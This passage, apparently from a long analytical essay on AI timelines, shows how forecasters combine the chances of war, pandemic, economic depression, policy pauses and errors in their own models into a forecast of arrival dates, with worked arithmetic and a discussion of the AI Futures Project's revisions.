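| Severe pandemic | 1% | 30% | 0.3% | 6 months to 2 years |
| Depression | 0.5% | 50% | 0.25% | 1–3 years |
| Collapse of AI investment alone | 4% | 25% | 1% | A few months to 3 years |

The products add up to 5.5% a year if we ignore overlaps. Taiwan is the largest source of disagreement. Someone who trusts the American officials might put an invasion at 1% and a blockade at 2%, which lowers the total to about 3%. Someone who accepts the forecasts of 4.5% for an invasion and 12% for any blockade gets about 7%.

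A 5.5% yearly chance of a two-year delay moves the median of the illustrative four-year forecast about five months later. The lag reduces this effect, although a few of the delays would last much longer than two years.

A war, pandemic or depression would do little to delay an AI that automates research by the end of 2027. Even if all chip deliveries stopped tomorrow, it would be delayed by only about five months. Transformative AI could be delayed more, because changing the whole economy would take more chips, power stations and robots than automating research inside one company. A war in 2028 could leave the world with AI that is capable of transforming the economy, but not enough of it to do so.

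## How should a forecaster allow for errors in the model itself?

A forecaster should estimate the chance that the model is wrong, decide which dates to expect if it is, and average the two forecasts, weighting each by its probability. This usually widens the range of dates. It moves the median later only if the model's dates are more likely to be too early than too late, and forecasters have found serious errors in both directions since 2025.

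### What a model's range leaves out

A timeline model is usually a set of equations with uncertain inputs. The computer draws a value for each input, calculates an arrival date, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of those dates is the model's range.

In the spring of 2026, for example, Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time of AI's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, the AI Futures Project reported. He also cut the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, the second change alone brings the milestone about six months closer.

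The simulation can account for uncertainty about inputs like these by drawing different values for each run. But every run uses the same equations, so if they leave out a bottleneck, it is missing from every run, whatever the inputs. Until August, the AI Futures Project's model left out the time it takes to train a new AI system after researchers improve the software. According to Lifland and colleagues, correcting this lowered the model's probability of very fast intelligence explosions.

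### The chance that the argument is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how much such flaws matter for catastrophes that scientists consider extremely unlikely, such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth. A calculation gives the probability of an event X only on the assumption that the argument behind it, A, is sound. The overall probability is

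P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where P(X | A) is the chance of X if the argument is sound. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe in that case, the overall chance is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

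For a timeline, X is arrival by a given date. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance of arrival by 2030. A forecaster thinks there is a 25% chance that the model is badly wrong, in which case they would put the chance of arrival by then at 30%. The overall chance is 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30%, or 60%. Repeating this for every date gives a mixture distribution like the ones used earlier for pauses.

Estimating P(A) is the hard part. Ord and colleagues suggest asking separately whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model applies it adequately, and whether the calculations are correct. "Adequate" means accurate enough for the purpose, so a model could be adequate for predicting the decade of arrival but not the year. Even if a forecaster gives "yes" a high probability on each question, say 90%, 80% and 95%, the chance that all three hold is 68%, which leaves a 32% chance of a serious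 flaw.

Mistakes are common even when people are careful. Ord and colleagues cite studies in which hospital staff got the dose wrong in about 1–2% of cases, and audits that found errors in about 88% of spreadsheets in use. Most of these spreadsheet errors are presumably small, but anyone who builds a forecast in a spreadsheet should test it on a case with a known answer.

Ord and colleagues argue that when a model gives a probability close to zero, allowing for error raises it, because almost any other estimate is higher. This is their reply to the objection that a flaw could just as easily make the event less likely. Allowing for error likewise lowers a probability close to 100%. A median is the date by which the event has a 50% probability, so allowing for error could move it either earlier or later. Doubt about the model moves the median later only if the forecaster would expect a later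 date without the model.

### titotal's critique of the AI 2027 model

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model behind *AI 2027*'s date for a superhuman coder. One of its central targets was a curve to which the forecasters had given about 40% of the probability. On this curve, AI's time horizon starts at 15 minutes and takes 4.5 months to double, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. However many doublings there are, they take no longer than

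4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever its starting value. When a Reddit user started the simulation at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. The simulation varied the first doubling time but used 10% in every run, so its range of forecasts left out uncertainty about one of the most important assumptions.

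titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to the same measurements. Both fitted closely and had three adjustable numbers, but one gave an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a time horizon of only a few months. The data couldn't show which was right.

Another complaint concerned the forecasters' preferred method, which was supposed to start from a trend in scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering. The code instead used dates the forecasters had chosen by judgment.

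Eli Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo, and awarded titotal $500 for finding mistakes. He conceded that a widely shared graph did not closely match the model's results. He also withdrew the argument that companies' shorter delays between training and releasing models supported the accelerating curve, after titotal showed that shorter delays would make the true trend slower. Lifland agreed that it might be better to drop RE-Bench from the method, and that the write-up should have explained how much the forecasters had relied on judgment.

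He disputed the broader criticism that the model rested on too little evidence to be useful. He argued that forecasters have to estimate important effects even before anyone has measured them, and that this was still the least bad model available. One reader replied that being the least bad was no defence if the forecasters had tuned the details to match their intuitions.

titotal was right about the structure of the model, and the published range was too narrow as a result. But it is harder to say which way the dates should have moved. A revised version, which Lifland had put online before the critique appeared, gave medians of 2029 and 2030 for the superhuman coder, about two years later than the original. At first he thought the critique would not move his overall median much, then added that it plausibly would. By July his median for AGI had moved from 2031 to 2033, partly because of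 corrections to the model and partly because of evidence that AI was slowing some programmers down.

Those changes all made the dates later. But in November 2026, Lifland put his median for the Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone than the superhuman coder, in 2027. If he is right this time, the corrected model was further from the truth than the flawed one. That would show that fixing real errors in a model can make its forecast worse, though it wouldn't vindicate the curve, since a model can give roughly the right date for bad reasons.

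### What the forecasters changed by judgment

The AI Futures Project's members also adjust the model's output for whatever they think it leaves out.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Adjustment to the model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Median from December 2028 to 2030 |
| Lifland, January 2026 | Automated Coder | Median about 1.5 years later |
| Lifland, January 2026 | TED-AI | Median about 1.5 years earlier |
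| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder | 70% by January 2030 cut to 60%; nearly 90% by January 2035 cut to 80% |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated Coder | Median one month earlier |

In January, Lifland moved his forecast for the Automated Coder later because he suspected mistakes in the model, and his forecast for top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) earlier because the model left out how AI could speed up progress by designing better chips and automating the rest of the economy. Together, these adjustments shortened the gap between the two medians by three years. In August he again added time for possible mistakes in the model, but less than he had in April 2025, because he and his colleagues had tested the new model more thoroughly than the *AI 2027* one. He also thought a shortage of good training data might cause some delay.

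Brendan Halstead's figures match the earlier calculation. A 25% chance that the model is wrong, with a 30% chance of arrival by January 2030 if it is, gives his 60%. The same 25% chance of error, with a 50% chance of arrival by January 2035 if the model is wrong, gives about 80%. He didn't explain his numbers this way, and other combinations fit too, but a reader who accepted these assumptions would agree with him.

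Halstead had reasons, according to Lifland and colleagues, to move the forecast both earlier and later. An earlier date was plausible because AI's judgment about which experiments to run seemed to be improving faster than expected, companies were investing more than the model assumed, and a rumoured backlog of improvements in training might produce unusually fast progress in 2026. A later date was plausible because AI systems might be too unreliable to replace programmers even once they were skilled enough. He then moved the median later for "unknown unknowns". For the step from the Automated Coder to TED-AI, he added a maximum length as well as the six-month minimum described earlier. In each simulated run, the maximum was two years, five years, ten years or unlimited, with equal probability.

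Lifland and Halstead both added time to their forecasts, partly to allow for problems they couldn't identify, although accounting for several of the omissions they knew about would have made the dates earlier.

### Three methods that shared an error

Kokotajlo adjusted the August forecast least, because three ways of estimating when the Automated Coder would arrive had given him nearly the same date. One extrapolates AI's time horizon. Another extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue to the level the forecaster would expect from a company with an Automated Coder. The third, which the group trusts most, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers.

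In the simplest version of the uplift method, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 in August 2026, with uplift minus one doubling every five months, and thought an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. The full model gave him an earlier date, partly because it lets AI speed up its own development.

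The group combined the methods as a weighted mixture, which limits the effect on the forecast if one method is wrong. Ord and colleagues similarly say that a second, independent argument reduces the chance of an undetected flaw.

These methods were not independent. They estimated how capable an Automated Coder would have to be, but all used the same model of how quickly AI would reach that level. Kokotajlo also chose the inputs for all of them, though he said he had not worked out the results in advance.

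The part shared by all three versions of the August model soon proved wrong. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by then.

The formula for updating probabilities shows how much a miss like this should reduce trust in a model. Suppose a forecaster had been 80% sure of the August model, and thought that if it was wrong, the speed-up had a 30% chance. After seeing it, the chance that the model is right falls to

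(0.8 × 4%) / (0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 30%) = 35%

The group looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion. It then tried several replacements, which gave quite different medians for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Keeping only the simulated runs that matched METR's estimate gave February 2027, while extrapolating from what Anthropic's staff said about their own productivity gave mid-2028. The first method still relies on equations that had just produced a bad prediction.

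METR's estimate is uncertain. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) METR's researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from the public report, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't check much of the reasoning.

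### Faster progress in pretraining

More evidence of an error towards late dates came from pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text. Researchers measure its results by loss, or log-perplexity, which is lower when the predictions are better. In November OpenAI published the loss of its models since GPT-3.5 on the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a post for METR, found that this loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast.

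The change in how fast loss falls greatly affects an extrapolation. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) says that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, and predicts further new abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. A fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one.

It is unclear how long the new rate will last. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated improvements all at once. If so, it makes more sense to average the two slow years with the nine fast months since. That gives a fall of about 0.06 a year, which is less than half the recent rate but more than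 twice the old one.

The measurements may also be misleading. Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artifact of how OpenAI measured loss, though Zvi, who reports this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), doubts it. Zvi also points out that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. AI improved enormously in that time, mostly through later stages of training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's own falling loss curve in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he notes that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

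The loss data are therefore a good reason to take a fast alternative seriously, but a poor basis for a new arrival date.

### Is it right to add time?

Some evidence supports always adding time for model error. A model is likely to leave out steps that nobody has thought of. In August, Lifland and colleagues fixed two problems in their model. Missing training time had made its dates too early, and an outdated assumption about how much AI was already helping would have done the same.

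Data on everyday use also suggest that some forecasts are too early. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) reports that, from June to October, the length of real tasks OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied. The post argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messier.

But the habit has failed recently. In August, Lifland was glad that he had forecast the superhuman coder for a later date than the model did, but three months later he expected an even harder milestone in 2027. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt also expected too little. Zvi notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

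The direction of the error may also depend on the milestone. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's report is evidence about automating AI research, but not about the next step, from a Superhuman AI Researcher to AI that matches experts in every field. That step may need data from outside AI research, which could take a long time to collect. He also thinks more computing power for experiments probably explains part of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, progress may not keep speeding up as AI takes over more of the work.

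A forecaster can give some weight to a slower model and some to a faster one, instead of adding a fixed number of years. In the illustrative forecast, the main model has a median of 4 years. Suppose the slower model has a median of 15 years and the faster one a median of 2, and all three follow the curve t² / (t² + M²), where M is the median.

| Weights | Median | Chance of arrival within 2 years | 90th percentile |
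|---|---|---|---|
| Main model only | 4.0 years | 20% | 12.0 years |
| 80% main, 20% slow | 4.9 years | 16% | 20.4 years |
| 80% main, 20% fast | 3.5 years | 26% | 11.0 years |
| 80% main, 10% slow, 10% fast | 4.1 years | 21% | 15.5 years |

At 4.9 years, for example, the main model gives a 60% chance of arrival and the slow model gives about 10%. The mixture in the second row therefore gives 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10%, or 50%.

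Giving the slow and fast alternatives equal weight moves the median by only about six weeks, but it moves the 90th percentile by three and a half years. The median moves only because the slow alternative is proportionally further from the main model, with a median almost four times as long, while the fast alternative's median is half as long. If the alternatives had medians of 1 and 16 years, a quarter of the main median and four times it, equal weights would leave the median at exactly 4.0 years.

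Adding a year to every date, by contrast, would cut the chance of transformative AI arriving within two years from 20% to 6%. That would be a strange response to doubts about the model, because it would make the forecaster more confident that transformative AI won't arrive soon.

The surprises of 2026 justify giving the fast alternative at least as much weight as the slow one when forecasting the automation of AI research. But Tadepalli's argument and the evidence from real work favour the slow alternative for transformative AI. Giving the slow alternative a weight of 15% and the fast one 5% would produce a median of 4.5 years, six months later than the main model alone.

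## What happens when the delays are combined and depend on one another?

A possible slowdown, catastrophe and model error together move the median further than the sum of their separate effects. In the example below, the median moves from 4.0 to 6.7 years, while the most likely date stays near 2.3 years. The result also depends on how the delays relate to the speed of AI progress. For example, a 30% chance of a very long pause can give a median of 6.2 years if pauses are more likely when progress is slow, or 9.4 years if they are more likely when it is fast.

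### A forecast with all three delays

Suppose a forecaster starts from the illustrative curve, F(t) = t² / (t² + 16), and divides the future into four cases that cannot overlap. The weights are round numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. If the model is wrong, the forecaster would use a curve of the same shape with a median of 15 years. The chance of arrival within t years is then

G(t) = 0.55 × F(t) + 0.25 × F(t − 4) + 0.10 × F(t − 8) + 0.10 × t² / (t² + 225)

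As before, a delayed curve is zero until the delay has passed. The overall chance reaches 50% at 6.7 years.

| Case | Weight | Chance of arrival within 6.7 years | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing disturbs the forecast | 55% | 73.7% | 40.5% |
| A slowdown adds 4 years | 25% | 31.3% | 7.8% |
| A catastrophe adds 8 years | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| The model is wrong | 10% | 16.6% | 1.7% |
| Total | 100% | | 50.0% |

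The chance of arrival within two years falls from 20% to 11%, and the chance within ten years falls from 86% to 70%. The 90th percentile moves from 12 to 18 years. The length of the catastrophe's delay does not affect the median as long as it exceeds 6.7 years, because any arrival delayed that long comes after the median.

The mode stays at 2.3 years, but only narrowly. The density there is 9.1% a year, and the slowdown creates a second peak of 8.5% a year at about 5.5 years. If the slowdown's weight rises from 25% to 28%, at the expense of the undisturbed case, the second peak becomes the higher one and the mode moves about three years later, while the median moves by only two months.

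### Why the effects don't add up

To find how much of the 2.7-year shift comes from each delay, a forecaster can take the full forecast and move one delay's weight to the undisturbed case, or start with no delays and introduce one. The two methods give different answers.

| Delay | Effect on the median when it is the only delay | Effect when the other two are also present |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |
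| Catastrophe | 0.5 years | 0.8 years |
| Model error | 0.4 years | 0.7 years |

The effects in the middle column add up to a little over two years and those in the last column to 3.2 years, but the actual shift is 2.7 years.

Each delay makes early arrival less probable, so the median moves later to make up the lost probability. On the undisturbed curve, the chance of arrival is 12.5% a year at year 4 but only 5.8% a year at year 6.7. Once other delays have pushed the median into years when arrival is less likely, losing the same amount of early probability moves it further.

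"The chance of a pause adds 1.7 years to my forecast" is therefore incomplete unless the forecaster says which other delays the forecast already includes. A fair way to divide the total shift is to add the delays in each of the six possible orders and average the years each one contributes. Economists call this average the Shapley value. It is 1.5 years for the slowdown, 0.7 for the catastrophe and 0.5 for model error, which add up to the total of 2.7.

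The effects on the mean simply add together. The slowdown adds 1.0 year, the catastrophe 0.8 and model error 1.7, which moves the mean from 6.3 to 9.8 years. Model error has the smallest effect on the median but the largest on the mean, because the replacement curve has such a long tail.

### Varying the slowdown

The next table shows the median for other slowdowns. The catastrophe and model error each keep a weight of 10%, and the undisturbed case gets the remaining weight. Without any slowdown, the median is 5.0 years.

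| Chance of a slowdown | Adds 6 months | Adds 2 years | Adds 4 years | Adds 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| 15% | 5.1 | 5.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| 25% | 5.2 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 9.3 |
| 40% | 5.3 | 6.1 | 7.4 | 11.7 |

For a six-month slowdown, the probability hardly matters. For a ten-year one, it matters more than anything else in the forecast.

The probability of a slowdown depends on its length, because longer slowdowns need more political support. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) ranks plans by the political will they require. Strong international cooperation allows about ten years for safety work, action by the US government alone allows one to three years, and a leading company that uses up its own lead has two to nine months. A 40% chance of a six-month slowdown is therefore much easier to believe than a 40% chance of a ten-year one.

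The AI Futures Project gives its ten-year Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, according to a podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox. In this example, that range gives medians for superintelligence from 5.5 to 7.9 years.

For transformative AI, the two left columns are more realistic, because a slowdown that adds four years would need China's cooperation and an unusually durable agreement.

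### If pauses are more likely when progress is fast

So far, the chance of a slowdown has not depended on how quickly AI advances. To see what changes when it does, suppose there is a 50% chance of a fast world, where the median time to transformative AI is 2 years, and a 50% chance of a slow world, where it is 8 years. In each world, the chance that transformative AI has arrived by year t is t² / (t² + M²), where M is that world's median. The overall median is 4.0 years, because by then the chance of arrival is 80% in the fast world and 20% in the slow one, which averages to 50%.

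Now add a very long pause that would start today. Its overall chance is 30% in each of the last three rows.

| Chance of a pause if the world is fast | Chance if it is slow | Median | Chance of arrival within 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 4.0 years | 28% |
| 10% | 50% | 6.2 years | 24% |
| 30% | 30% | 7.8 years | 20% |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 15% |

A pause delays the median more in fast worlds than in slow ones because it prevents more early arrivals. Without a pause, the milestone would arrive within 7.8 years in 94% of fast worlds but only 49% of slow ones. Moving some of the chance of a pause from slow worlds to fast ones therefore prevents more arrivals within that time than it restores.

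The relationship matters much less for short pauses. If the pause lasts two years, all three ways of dividing the 30% give a median of 4.7 or 4.8 years. A forecaster who expects only brief slowdowns can therefore ignore the relationship, but one who thinks a long ban is possible should estimate its chance separately for fast and slow progress.

### Which delays depend on the speed of progress?

Fast progress probably makes a pause more likely. In 2026, for example, AI progress accelerated, AI systems caused alarming incidents, and the heads of leading companies began to call for a slower pace. Job losses could have a similar effect. Sarma and colleagues report that some experts expect AI to spread slowly partly because of public resistance and political backlash, particularly where AI threatens jobs.

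But people can only react to progress they can see. Sarma and colleagues contrast two views of how AI will pass the human level. On the gradual view, which they associate with Paul Christiano, each improvement reaches the public and has visible effects before the next big advance, so people get warning signs and have years to respond. On the rapid view, AI automates research inside a company and improves faster than outsiders can follow. If the rapid view is right, it may be that nobody pauses in time when progress is fastest. The chance of a pause would then rise with the speed of progress up to a point and fall beyond it.

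Fast progress may also make war more likely. The earlier worry that China might act against an American breakthrough depends on its leaders expecting one. According to Lawfare, it is debatable whether they do, but quicker progress in American laboratories, continued export controls and heated rhetoric could force them to reconsider. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues warn that AI capabilities could start wars by undermining deterrence, and that rapid automation could destabilize economies. A war or depression caused this way would delay the milestone as much as one unrelated to AI.

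Slow progress, on the other hand, gives every delay more time to occur. The permanent stop with a 5% yearly chance comes before the milestone in 38% of cases when the median is eight years, but in only 13% of fast worlds. For the stop to come first as often in fast worlds as it does with the eight-year median, alarm about fast progress would have to raise its yearly chance nearly fourfold, to about 19%. The 50% and 10% in the last row of the table would require a much stronger reaction.

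The two effects partly cancel out, so it is reasonable to start by assuming the same total chance of a pause in fast and slow worlds. Assuming the same yearly chance is not neutral, because it makes delays much more common in slow worlds.

### How one delay changes another

A war between the United States and China would probably end talks on slowing AI and give both governments a reason to race. It might also make a later agreement harder to keep by narrowing the American lead in chips. In Gan's model, a follower with as much computing power as the paused leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. The two countries would then need about 2.7 times as much monitoring to deter cheating.

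War therefore makes one cause of delay less likely while creating another, and military spending could offset part of the delay. The price on a play-money market, *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, implied an 18% chance that a war would bring AGI closer, so most traders seem to expect the loss of chips to matter more than military spending. One participant argued that a war would probably be too short for military research to outweigh the disruption to chip supply. The price is weak evidence, since few people have traded on the market and it cancels all bets if there is no war.

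A depression would cut investment, but the resulting delay depends on whether AI can keep speeding up its own improvement through software alone. Whitfill and colleagues' estimates assume that it cannot. If it can, a shortage of money for new chips would delay the milestone by less. Lost investment would therefore cause the longest delays in scenarios where progress was already slow.

A depression might also make an agreement easier to reach. Companies that couldn't afford their next data centres would give up less by promising not to build them, and if some went bankrupt, fewer would have to agree. But a government facing high unemployment might refuse to restrain one of the few industries still growing. Which effect would be stronger is unclear, so there is little reason to raise or lower the chance of a slowdown if a depression occurs.

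### When delays overlap

The main example treats its four cases as mutually exclusive, but a slowdown, a war and model error could occur in any combination. If the 25%, 10% and 10% are independent probabilities, the undisturbed case has a weight of 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 61%, instead of 55%. Including all eight combinations, from no delays to all three, lowers the median from 6.7 years to 6.4.

The median is earlier still if delays tend to occur together. If catastrophes happened only in worlds that also had a slowdown, the median would be 5.9 years, because more worlds would have no delay at all. The distribution would also have a longer tail, because some worlds would have two delays.

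Yearly chances need similar care. Gan points out that hazards add up over time, so that a hazard of 1% a month for a year is a cumulative hazard of 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. The hazards of different delays add up too. For two independent delays with hazards h₁ and h₂, the chance that at least one begins within T years is

1 − e^(−(h₁ + h₂) × T)

Yearly chances of 10% and 5% correspond to hazards of 0.105 and 0.051, which add up to 0.156 per year. Over three years, that gives about a 37% chance of at least one delay. Adding the percentages instead would overstate the chance as 45%.

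Eight cases are manageable, but each new delay doubles the list. Forecasters can shorten it by dropping combinations that make little sense. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) does this with a method called cross-impact balance, in which experts score how strongly each state of one factor favours each state of another. Suppose fast progress scores +2 for an agreement and war scores −3, with the opposite scores for no agreement. In a world with both fast progress and war, an agreement totals −1 and no agreement totals +1. A scenario is consistent only if every factor is in its highest-scoring state, so a scenario that combines fast progress, war and an agreement would be inconsistent.

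This finds combinations that fit together but doesn't show how likely they are. In a related technique, cross-impact analysis, experts estimate how likely each event is and how the other events would change that likelihood. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) describes the technique as very complex, but a forecaster with three delays can do a simpler version by asking, for example, how likely an agreement would be after a war.

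A simulation can then use these answers directly. Each run goes through the following steps:

1. Draw the speed of progress, and from it the amount of full-speed work left before the milestone.
2. Go forward one month at a time, and draw whether a slowdown, war or depression begins. The monthly chances can depend on the speed of progress and on what has already happened.
3. Add the work done that month. If two delays overlap, use the rate that the tighter limit allows.
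4. Stop when the work is complete, and record the date.

Step 3 prevents double counting. Suppose a milestone needs five years of full-speed work. A slowdown halves the speed from year 2 to year 6, and a chip shortage cuts it to a quarter from year 4 to year 7. The slowdown alone would delay the milestone by 2 years, and the shortage alone by 2.25. Together they delay it by 3.25 years, so it arrives after 8.25 years. This is less than the 4.25-year sum of the separate delays because the shortage is the tighter limit from year 4 to year 6, and the slowdown adds no delay in that period.

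Drawing the speed once per run also lets one cause affect several results. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) notes that a failure at one stage of a process can affect later stages, and that an outside event can affect several stages at once. A simulation that draws every delay separately would miss both effects. The monthly chances are still guesses, and a simulation can make them look more precise than they are, so it is worth rerunning the simulation with the least certain chances halved, and again with them doubled.

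### Updating as time passes without a pause

Suppose the 25% is the chance that a slowdown begins within the next five years. With a constant hazard, this is 5.6% a year. After one year without a slowdown, the chance that one begins in the remaining four years is

1 − 0.75^(4/5) = 21%

But the chance of a slowdown beginning in the next five years is still 25%. The forecaster needs the chance that one begins before the milestone, which is about 21% if the milestone is now a year nearer and still 25% if the technical forecast has moved a year later.

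A year without a slowdown should also lower a forecaster's estimate of the yearly chance of one. Suppose a forecaster assigns a 25% probability to that chance being 3%, 50% to it being 10%, and 25% to it being 25%. The average estimate is 12%. It falls to 11.3% after one year without a slowdown and to 10% after three. News such as a signed limit on training or a new antitrust exemption should usually change the estimate much more than another year without a slowdown.

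If pauses are more likely when progress is fast, the absence of one is evidence that progress is slow. In the last row of the fast-and-slow example, the median is 9.4 years. If the forecaster learns at once that there will be no pause, the chance that the world is fast falls from 50% to 36%, because half the fast worlds would have paused but only a tenth of the slow ones. The median then falls to 5.2 years, rather than the 4.0 it would be if that chance had stayed at 50%. This inference is useful only when nobody can measure the speed directly. A forecaster with good data on AI progress should rely on the data.

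The chance that the model is wrong also needs updating. In the main example, if neither a slowdown nor a catastrophe is coming, that chance is 10 / 65, or 15%. After four years without either, and without the milestone, it rises to 25%, because the chance of reaching it by then was 50% under the main model and only 7% under the slower one.

A forecaster can update a simulation by deleting the runs that events have ruled out, such as those in which a pause has already begun, or by keeping all the runs and changing their weights. In August, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project reweighted his simulated runs to match his own view of when the Automated Coder would arrive. Each run also contained a date for top-expert-dominating AI, so the reweighting changed that forecast too and kept the link between the two milestones.

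Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what would trigger a reassessment. Their examples are AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks, and the automation of more than half of AI research. Either would require a forecaster to revise the assumptions behind the slower scenarios. They also warn that yearly reviews will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s. For a milestone that may arrive in 2027, a forecaster should review the weights at least every few months.
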